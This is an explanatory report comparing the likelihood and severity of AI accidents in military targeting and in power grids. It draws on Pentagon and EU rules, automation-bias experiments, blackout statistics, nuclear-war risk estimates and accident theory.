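KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes October findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously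 monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised positions. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later if nobody has planned for it.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, a person has had to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical military software. The code must also pass much the same checks as code written by hand.

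Anti-drone weapons, by contrast, can now enter service faster. According to the Pentagon announcement reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days, and the services won't repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later reissued the counter-drone memo. Reusing sound test results saves time at little risk, but Patriot's history shows that people can easily overlook a change in a weapon's surroundings.

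### Who has to approve an action?

CISA and its partners advise infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before staff know about it. Where AI does adjust controls, they suggest making the system wait for a person when a reading is unusual or crosses a threshold.

Directive 3000.09 is looser. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each target. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target, then leave the weapon to find a particular radar.

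The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says that people now initiate actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says future wars may require fully autonomous systems, but acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing only current systems. Moving people from initiating actions to monitoring them would still be a large change, because a monitor has to notice an error in time to stop it.

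### Does human approval catch errors?

Experiments suggest that people often miss a machine's errors even when the correct information is in front of them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced important events. The aid was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew the gauges were always accurate.

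When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

An aid could still reduce missed events if it caught enough of them. If people respond to every event the aid announces and miss 41% of those it doesn't, an aid that catches 90% of events leaves 10% × 41%, or 4.1%, unnoticed. That is worse than the 3% that people missed alone. With an aid that catches 99%, the share falls to 0.41%. The break-even point is about 93%. The real threshold would differ for trained staff, and it might rise as the aid improved, because people check a reliable machine less.

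Adding a second person may not reduce errors much. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow wrong instructions. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events. That is discouraging for control rooms, where a missing alarm helped cause the 2003 blackout.

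Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a different kind of training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. Even so, about a fifth of all participants later accepted a false diagnosis.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment closer to military work, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could change their answers after receiving advice, which in some cases came from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course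 could therefore make an analyst more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The participants faced no real threat or consequences for mistakes, so the size of the effect in combat is unknown.

Critics of military AI argue that faster targeting makes these weaknesses worse. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure real control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Israeli magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members early in the Gaza war (cited in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). According to the magazine, staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time, and some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli military disputes this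 account and says analysts checked targets independently.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 180 targets an hour. If 10% were wrong, the reviewer would have to find 18 errors an hour without time to open a second source. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says bad analysts have always passed on claims without asking where they came from, but AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the underlying data.

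Defenders of human control reply that these are problems of design and management. An interface could show the date of each image and hide the AI's recommendation until the analyst records a judgement. A commander could limit targets to the number that staff can properly check. Palantir's new feature for re-examining the intelligence behind a target shows that some of this is practical. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, expects AI to determine targets one day, but says people must first be confident that it will direct violence "only where we intend".

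The experiments partly support the defenders, since some training made people check more, but none of it brought their performance up to that of people working without an aid. Time is probably the most useful remedy. When there isn't any, as in a missile attack or a grid collapse, safety depends much more on decisions engineers made beforehand.

### Laws and standards for grids

The CISA guidance is voluntary. North America's reliability standards, by contrast, carry fines. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, after the Ohio blackout, and regulators began to enforce them in 2007. NERC doesn't appear to have issued a mandatory standard specifically for AI, but its existing ones apply to some tasks whichever software performs them:

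| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves open for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission operations (TOP-001) | An assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes | How accurate an AI tool must be |
| Real-time monitoring (TOP-010) | A warning to staff when the alarm program fails | A program that is running but ranks alarms badly |
| Operator credentials (PER-003) | Certified staff in control rooms | Whether they can judge AI advice |
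| Relay loading (PRC-023) | Relay settings that tolerate specified overloads | How to test a relay that learned its behaviour |
| Configuration changes (CIP-010) | Authorised and recorded changes to important control systems | Whether an updated model gives good advice |

The alarm rule would have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, because it addresses the silent failure that misled them. But it wouldn't catch an AI assistant that was working normally and listed the crucial alarm on the third page.

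Much of the AI now in use falls outside these standards. They cover the high-voltage system, generally lines of 100 kilovolts and above, so they leave out most local networks and household batteries. The cybersecurity standards apply mainly to equipment whose failure could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that forecasts the next day's demand may not be covered, even though a bad forecast could leave the region short of power.

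The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system meant to serve as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document it, build in automatic logging, and design it so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The utility must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs for at least six months. In most infrastructure cases, the supplier can assess its own compliance without an outside inspector.

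These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before then will mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Utilities could therefore install a good deal of AI under the old rules and keep using it for years.

The definition of a safety component is also open to interpretation. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A model that shuts down an overheating transformer seems to fit that description, while a demand forecast probably doesn't. A controller that the grid needs in order to run is harder to classify.

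### Rules for armed forces

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A European army could therefore use an image-recognition model without meeting requirements that would apply to a power company using the same model to protect a substation.

The law of war still requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These rules also apply to autonomous weapons, but they don't specify an acceptable error rate or a minimum time for checking a target.

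On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules. The memorandum also calls for tests of AI systems' security and reliability, according to *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

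Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the revision in a letter to Hegseth, warning that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might trick a hastily deployed weapon into causing such an accident to get an ally to close its bases to US forces. Annual reviews have an advantage because the technology has changed a great deal since 2023, but whether they make weapons safer depends on what officials change.

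Congress could make parts of the process harder to drop. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law. Another provision, catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory, would require the defense secretary to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

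Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. The company sued after the administration moved to cut it off from government work, AP reports. Even if a contract restricts one supplier's model, the Pentagon can buy a different one.

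International commitments are narrower still. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning, where a false alarm could mislead the person making the decision.

Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other weapons, have produced no binding limits on autonomy. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the treaty's 128 parties gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*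 (2026).

About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, called it a missed opportunity.

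Such a ban would address some of the most dangerous failures, including two navies' boats firing on each other. It would do little about Minab or the Chinese ship, because people made the final decisions in both cases.

### What the public learns afterwards

Investigators usually publish much more about a large blackout than about a mistaken strike:

| Event | What officials published | Time taken |
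|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Full sequence of failures, causes and 46 recommendations | Under eight months |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | A factual report, then causes and recommendations | About five months, then about eleven |
| US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | A redacted report of more than 3,000 pages | About seven months |
| School in Minab, 2026 | No investigation report by late November | Almost nine months without one |

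A military can publish a detailed account of an accident when its leaders choose to, as the US military did after its attack on a hospital in Kunduz. An American aircraft killed 42 people at the hospital, which was run by Médecins Sans Frontières, after the crew mistook the building for a Taliban position. The report described faulty equipment, bad communication and rushed preparation, which other units could learn from. But the US military investigated itself, and the charity did not get the independent inquiry it requested.

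Grid investigations have gaps too, such as the missing fault recordings in Spain, and companies may withhold details that would help an attacker. But unlike militaries, neighbouring grid operators share the same network and need to know why it failed. In North America, regulators can also turn the findings into rules, as they did with relay settings and alarm failures after the 2003 blackout.

Armed forces have a better reason for secrecy, because an enemy who learned how software misidentifies a vehicle could use that knowledge to deceive it. That reason hardly applies to failures caused by an outdated database entry or a reviewer who had no time to check it. The Pentagon could describe those failures without revealing how its sensors work.

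Even an open inquiry would need records of what the AI did. CISA and its partners want infrastructure owners to log an AI system's inputs and outputs and to mark its actions separately from those of human users. A Department of Defense directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit the technology in autonomous weapons, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that an analyst uses. If nobody saves the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers, investigators may never learn whether the analyst or the chatbot introduced the mistake.

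## Where are AI accidents likelier, and where would they be worse?

Serious AI accidents are probably more common in armed forces than in electricity grids today, because armed forces already act on AI output on a large scale, while grids use it mostly for forecasts and advice. The worst military outcome, a nuclear war, would also be far worse than the worst blackout. But nobody has counted enough AI accidents in either setting to calculate a rate. The best substitute is each sector's record of failures that didn't involve AI, which indicates how often errors get past the safeguards and how much harm they do.

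### How often do large blackouts happen?

US utilities must report any disturbance that cuts off more than 300 MW of demand or 50,000 customers. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, counted about 12 blackouts a year of at least 300 MW between 1984 and 2006. They found no decline over those years, even after adjusting for growing demand, although they had expected better computers and controls to reduce the number.

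Blackouts were 3.9 times as frequent between 3 and 7 p.m. as between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., partly because of afternoon storms and perhaps also because the grid was under more strain. An AI controller's mistake would therefore be more likely to spread at 5 p.m. than at midnight.

Sizes vary enormously. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, studied 22 years of records and worked out what to expect from the western grid over 200 years:

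| Size of blackout | Expected number in 200 years | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 MW | 810 | 3 months |
| Over 500 MW | 441 | 5 months |
| Over 1,000 MW | 243 | 10 months |
| Over 5,000 MW | 45 | 4 to 5 years |
| Over 10,000 MW | 18 | 11 years |

These numbers roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a blackout exceeds x megawatts is proportional to x^−α. For the western grid, α is about 1, so a blackout ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

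In August 1996, the western grid had a blackout of 30,390 MW. The average western blackout in these records was about 1,500 MW. If sizes had followed an exponential distribution with that average, which has a thinner tail, a blackout as large as the 1996 one would occur less than once in 100 million years.

### Why the largest blackouts carry the most risk

Large blackouts also tend to cost more per megawatt if they last longer than small ones. Carreras and colleagues assumed that a blackout's duration grows with the square root of its size, so its cost grows with size to the power of 1.5. A blackout ten times as large then costs about 32 times as much but is only about ten times as rare, so it contributes more to the average loss than the smaller one.

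On that assumption, western blackouts over 1,000 MW carried about 12 times the total risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost grew only in proportion to size, the ratio was less than 3. Hines and colleagues found no significant link between size and duration, which favours the lower ratio, but they warn that the records of duration are poor. The larger blackouts carry more risk by either calculation.

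A heavy tail also makes averages misleading. Engineers who estimated the average size of a western blackout from a single year's records would come within 500 MW of the true figure only 15% of the time. Yearly totals also vary widely. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), North American operators deliberately cut off customers because of energy shortages for 71 hours in 2021, none in 2023 and less than half an hour in 2024. A utility that installed an AI system and then had five years without a large blackout would have learned very little about the system's effect on large blackouts.

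Engineers can extend the power law to estimate the size of a "100-year blackout", one with a 1% chance of happening in any year. Hines and colleagues put it at 186,000 MW for North America, three times the size of the 2003 blackout, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark*. That is far larger than any blackout on record. Carreras and colleagues note that in some theoretical models, the very largest blackouts are much rarer than the power law predicts.

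### Would AI change the tail?

The answer depends partly on why blackout sizes follow a power law, and researchers disagree about the reason. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) compares blackout records with a sandpile model. As grains fall on the pile, its slopes steepen until an avalanche of almost any size can start. In this explanation, growing demand uses up a grid's spare capacity and each large blackout prompts upgrades that restore some of it, so the grid tends to stay near the point where a small failure can spread widely.

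In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen confirm the heavy tail but doubt this explanation, because the times between blackouts don't follow the pattern they would expect from a sandpile. Carreras and colleagues reply that these times depend on what triggers blackouts, such as storms, and reveal little about how far a failure spreads. They also find that random triggers explain the times well if the frequency of triggers changes slowly over the years.

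*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation for why blackout sizes follow a power law. City sizes follow one too, with a very similar exponent, so blackout sizes may reflect how many people live in the places that lose power.

If the sandpile explanation is right, companies may use AI to send more power over the same lines, which would cancel the gain in safety. If city sizes are responsible, AI would mainly affect how often blackouts start, since it can't change where people live. Both processes could operate at once. Carreras and colleagues add that some ways of preventing small blackouts make large ones more likely, sometimes years later. If small outages fell after a utility adopted AI, its customers would benefit, but the drop would be weak evidence that a regional blackout had become less likely.

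### How often does grid protection go wrong?

Protective relays give a baseline for how often automatic grid equipment makes mistakes. A misoperation occurs when protection trips without good reason or fails to trip when it should. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection operated.

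NERC counted fewer misoperations in 2024 than in any of the previous four years, and the overall rate has been falling. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations on the western grid, or 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a 2024 rate of nearly 6% for the region that covers much of the Midwest, its lowest in six years.

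Conventional protection operates incorrectly about one time in 20. Most of these misoperations are unnecessary trips, which the N-1 rule usually makes harmless. They matter more when the grid is already in trouble. RTO Insider reports that misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances that NERC recorded in 2024, down from 46 of 70 the year before. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* quotes a NERC finding that misoperations have made most cascading outages worse.

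An AI controller could match this record without being perfect. But the same error rate wouldn't make it as safe, because a thousand copies of one model could all make the same mistake at once.

The grid's margin for such mistakes may also be shrinking. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest annual report, says conventional power stations were unexpectedly unavailable 9.2% of the time in 2025, compared with 7% to 8% in the past. With less reserve, a forecast error that was harmless a few years ago could leave a region short of power. Also in 2025, data centres twice dropped more than 1,000 MW of demand.

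### What have large blackouts cost?

Three recent blackouts give a sense of the damage. AI isn't known to have caused any of them.

| Blackout | People affected | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About 50 million | About 90 in New York City, by one estimate | $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States |
| Texas, 2021 | More than 4.5 million | 246 by the official count, about 700 by another estimate | $80 billion to $130 billion, including other storm damage |
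| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Most of the two countries' mainland population | About eight, according to press reports | €1.6 billion to €4.5 billion |

The cost figure for the 2003 blackout comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the economist Kiesling cites. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the normal number for the season. Most of the roughly 90 extra deaths it found were from illness rather than accidents, so a count of obvious blackout victims would have missed them.

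Texas suffered the most deaths, although far fewer people lost power. During a severe freeze in February 2021, gas wells and power stations failed, and ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand. The cuts prevented the whole Texas grid from collapsing, but some homes had no heating for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths by comparing total deaths with the usual number. Neither count separates out the people who would have survived if the power had stayed on.

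The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's cost range for Texas has the same problem, since it includes burst pipes and other damage from the freeze. The employers' federation CEOE estimated Spain's loss at €1.6 billion, while analysts at the bank RBC put the combined cost for Spain and Portugal at €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion.

The weather during an outage and how long it lasts evidently matter as much as the number of people affected. Spain and Portugal lost power on a mild spring day and had restored their transmission systems by early the next morning. If an AI forecast left a region short of power during a week of extreme cold, far more people could die, even if the outage covered a smaller area.

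### What would a $100 billion blackout take?

GovAI's 2026 report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimated that a blackout would have to affect about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion in damage. The report concerns deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show how likely an accident is, but its estimate is useful for judging how severe one could be.

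The estimate works out at about $140 per person per day. The 2003 blackout fits this fairly well, with losses in the United States of $80 to $200 per person if it lasted one day for the average person. Texas fits badly because its losses may have reached $100 billion with less than a twentieth as many people affected, though an unknown part of those losses came from other storm damage.

GovAI calculates that the $100 billion blackout in its scenario would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Accidents have come much closer to that scale. The 2003 blackout caused perhaps 50 million person-days without power, about a fourteenth of the 700 million in GovAI's scenario.

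A long blackout would still be hard to cause by accident, because no attacker would keep disrupting the grid while operators tried to restore it. An AI error that only disconnected equipment would probably cause an outage of hours or a few days, about as long as the 2003 and 2025 blackouts. To keep 100 million people without power for a week, the error would also have to damage many turbines or transformers, or coincide with weather that stopped repairs.

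Estimates of the worst case vary widely. Insurance Journal describes a scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which hackers cut power to 93 million Americans. Lloyd's put the economic losses at $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. These losses are between two and ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people, so the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about duration and indirect losses.

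### How often do armed forces hit the wrong people?

In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces killed 35 of their own troops, about 24% of US combat deaths. The US military had long put the share in earlier wars at around 2%, but the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, concluded in *Who Goes There* (1993) that this was much too low. The 1991 share was also high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans, so the percentage alone can't show whether troops had become worse at telling friend from foe.

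Counts of civilian deaths are even less certain. The US-led coalition against Islamic State carried out nearly 35,000 air and artillery strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 onwards and acknowledged unintentionally killing at least 1,417 civilians. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, estimates that it killed at least 8,000.

For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's own figures. They examined only part of Iraq, and the rate may have been lower elsewhere. But they also interviewed survivors, while the coalition often relied on aerial video.

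If the coalition's rate had applied to the 13,000 targets that the US struck early in the 2026 Iran war, about 80 strikes would have killed civilians. At Khan and Gopal's rate, 2,600 would have. The two wars differ too much for either number to be a forecast, but the gap shows how little is known about the error rate that AI might raise or lower.

Most civilian deaths in war aren't accidents in the sense used here. Commanders sometimes expect a strike to kill civilians and order it anyway. The civilian deaths the coalition caused came mostly from decisions made without modern AI, but they are still relevant because many began with errors that AI could repeat or prevent, such as mistaking a family home for a headquarters.

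A single mistaken strike can kill as many people as a large blackout. The strike on the school in Minab killed more than 150 people by most counts, while about eight died in the Iberian blackout. Strikes and blackouts differ much more in how far the harm can grow afterwards.

### How likely is an accidental nuclear war?

No one can measure the probability of such a war, because one has never happened. Analysts instead break the path to war into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply the estimates.

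Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, did this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only wars that grow out of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962:

1. He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to such a crisis, or 0.06 a year.
2. He assumed that one in three would do so, since one had.
3. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%.
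4. He put the chance that this would lead to full-scale nuclear war at between 10% and 50% too.

The result is

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005 a year,

or between one war in 5,000 years and one in 200.

The first two numbers are based on a handful of events, and the last two on Hellman's judgement. His range includes wars in which leaders escalate deliberately, which would not be accidents, but leaves out false alarms in quieter times, such as the one in 1979.

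Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) model false alarms more directly in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, combining how often they occur with the chance that leaders would believe one and launch. They use Cold War records of alarms at NORAD, but nobody has data on how often leaders would launch in response, so the high and low ends of their estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

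In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed nuclear experts and people with strong forecasting records on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5% and the forecasters' was 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly over about 20 years. These annual figures are a rough check on Hellman's range. Both fall within it, but they cover every cause of nuclear war, so the chance of an accidental one must be smaller.

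The 80 years without a nuclear war don't show which of Hellman's rates is closer to the truth. The world would have had about a two in three chance of getting through that period at his highest rate and a 98% chance at his lowest.

A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in Nature Food that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years.

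Even a small contribution from AI could therefore matter. If a war killed 100 million people, well below those estimates, Hellman's rates would imply an average loss of 20,000 to 500,000 lives a year. If AI raised the chance of war by a hundredth of its present level, it would add an average of 200 to 5,000 deaths a year. That increase is hypothetical, and AI might instead reduce the chance of war by helping officers recognise false alarms.

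### When two risks have the same average

The following numbers are invented. One system has an accident that costs $10 billion every 20 years, and another has one that costs $5 trillion every 10,000 years. Both lose an average of $0.5 billion a year:

$10 billion ÷ 20 = $5 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $0.5 billion.

The first average is much easier to check. In 100 years of records, the first system would typically have five accidents. That count would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one accident in 62 years to one in 9 years, or an average loss of about $0.16 billion to $1.2 billion a year.

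The second system would almost certainly have no accidents in 100 years. With the same confidence, that record would rule out only rates higher than one accident every 33 years on average. The average loss could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $150 billion a year.

Experts can narrow the range by studying how the second system works, but their uncertainty also affects the average loss. Suppose they think a rate of once in 1,000 years and a rate of once in 100,000 years are equally likely. The estimate of once in 10,000 years is midway between them on a scale of powers of ten. The two rates give average losses of $5 billion and $0.05 billion. The average of those is about $2.5 billion, which is five times the original figure and comes nearly all from the higher rate.

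Blackouts are common enough that a grid company can compare its AI system's record with decades of data, at least for ordinary failures. Nuclear war is so rare that a government that puts AI into its early-warning system will probably never have enough data to tell whether the AI has doubled or halved the risk.

### Trading, aviation, roads and hospitals

In the sectors below, some of the best-known automation accidents had nothing to do with machine learning.

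Trading accidents happen fast, but people can often reverse them. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an investment fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed a simple rule rather than a trained model. According to the US market regulators' report, it adjusted its sales to recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time. As other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before it recovered most of the loss. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

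On 1 August 2012, old code on a server at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, began sending out millions of orders. A technician had failed to install new software on that server, one of eight. The firm couldn't undo the mistake, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and never recovered as an independent company. No AI was involved, and the error did little lasting damage to the wider market.

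Aviation accidents are rare but deadly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS was conventional software, but relying on a single sensor is dangerous for AI too.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more such crashes over the fleet's 45-year life, or one every three years. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, which armed forces would find hard to do with a faulty weapon during a war.

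Road vehicles do use modern AI, and they provide some of the best data on it. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, usually one or two at a time. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities, and found that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Kusano works for Waymo, but the company publishes much of the underlying data, so others can check the results.

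Even this record is too short to measure deaths. At the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had less than one fatal crash over that distance. The record also provides little evidence about failures that affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many Waymo taxis stopped in the streets because they all responded similarly to the dark signals. The company suspended its service. The taxis didn't cause the blackout, but they made it harder for other traffic to get through.

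In hospitals, AI errors can go unnoticed because the patients are already ill. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors may have recognised many of the missed cases themselves, so the study doesn't show how many patients the model harmed. Each error can harm only one patient, but hundreds of hospitals used the same model.

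### Are some systems bound to have accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems combine tight coupling with *complex interactions*, in which parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see.

Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex, but there is time to correct mistakes, and a dam is tightly coupled, but its engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. When a system has both features, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow thought the two features also call for opposite kinds of management, because complexity requires staff to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires them to immediately follow a rehearsed procedure.

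Perrow charted dozens of systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they were. He placed power grids among the tightly coupled but simpler systems. He placed military early warning among the complex systems, along with nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons, though he judged it less tightly coupled than those two.

Grids look more complex now than that placement suggests. In Ohio in 2003, an alarm program failed while trees were overgrown and a neighbour's monitoring software was faulty, and the problems combined. In Spain in 2025, operators succeeded in damping oscillations, but their actions helped to raise the voltage. AI could make grids more complex still by linking forecasts, batteries and market bids through models that nobody can fully inspect. AI that left less time for decisions would make early-warning systems more tightly coupled.

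A group at the University of California, Berkeley, was more hopeful. It studied why some organisations doing dangerous work had so few accidents. Its original cases were air traffic control, two US Navy aircraft carriers and the power grid of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes how these "high-reliability organisations" worked. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and were rewarded for reporting their own mistakes. In an emergency, authority moved from the most senior person to whoever knew most about the problem, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

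This seems to answer Perrow's point about management, because the same crew could follow strict routines in calm periods and improvise under pressure. Critics reply that the Berkeley group chose organisations that were already succeeding. An organisation with a small chance of disaster each year could also have a good record over a few decades.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the high-reliability view to do better, but he found more dangerous incidents in the records than he had expected, and some safeguards had caused new problems. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to give extra warning of an attack. On 28 October 1962, its operators reported a missile on its way to Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon,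 and they confused the two. Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame stopped units learning from such episodes.

High-reliability methods suit power grids better than war, because grid operators work on the real system every day and publish their major failures, while early-warning officers may spend a whole career without seeing an attack. AI could weaken these methods in both settings. The methods depend on staff who know the equipment well enough to sense that something is wrong, and people who mainly monitor an AI program have fewer chances to gain that knowledge.

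### Forecasts of AI accidents in infrastructure

Published assessments of AI in infrastructure mostly describe risks without giving probabilities. In a 2024 study for RAND, Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy assessed the risks that infrastructure using AI would face over the next ten years. They drew on research about "smart cities", which use sensors and software to manage services such as traffic and lighting. This research is a reasonable guide to how AI might spread through city services, but it is less relevant to high-voltage grids.

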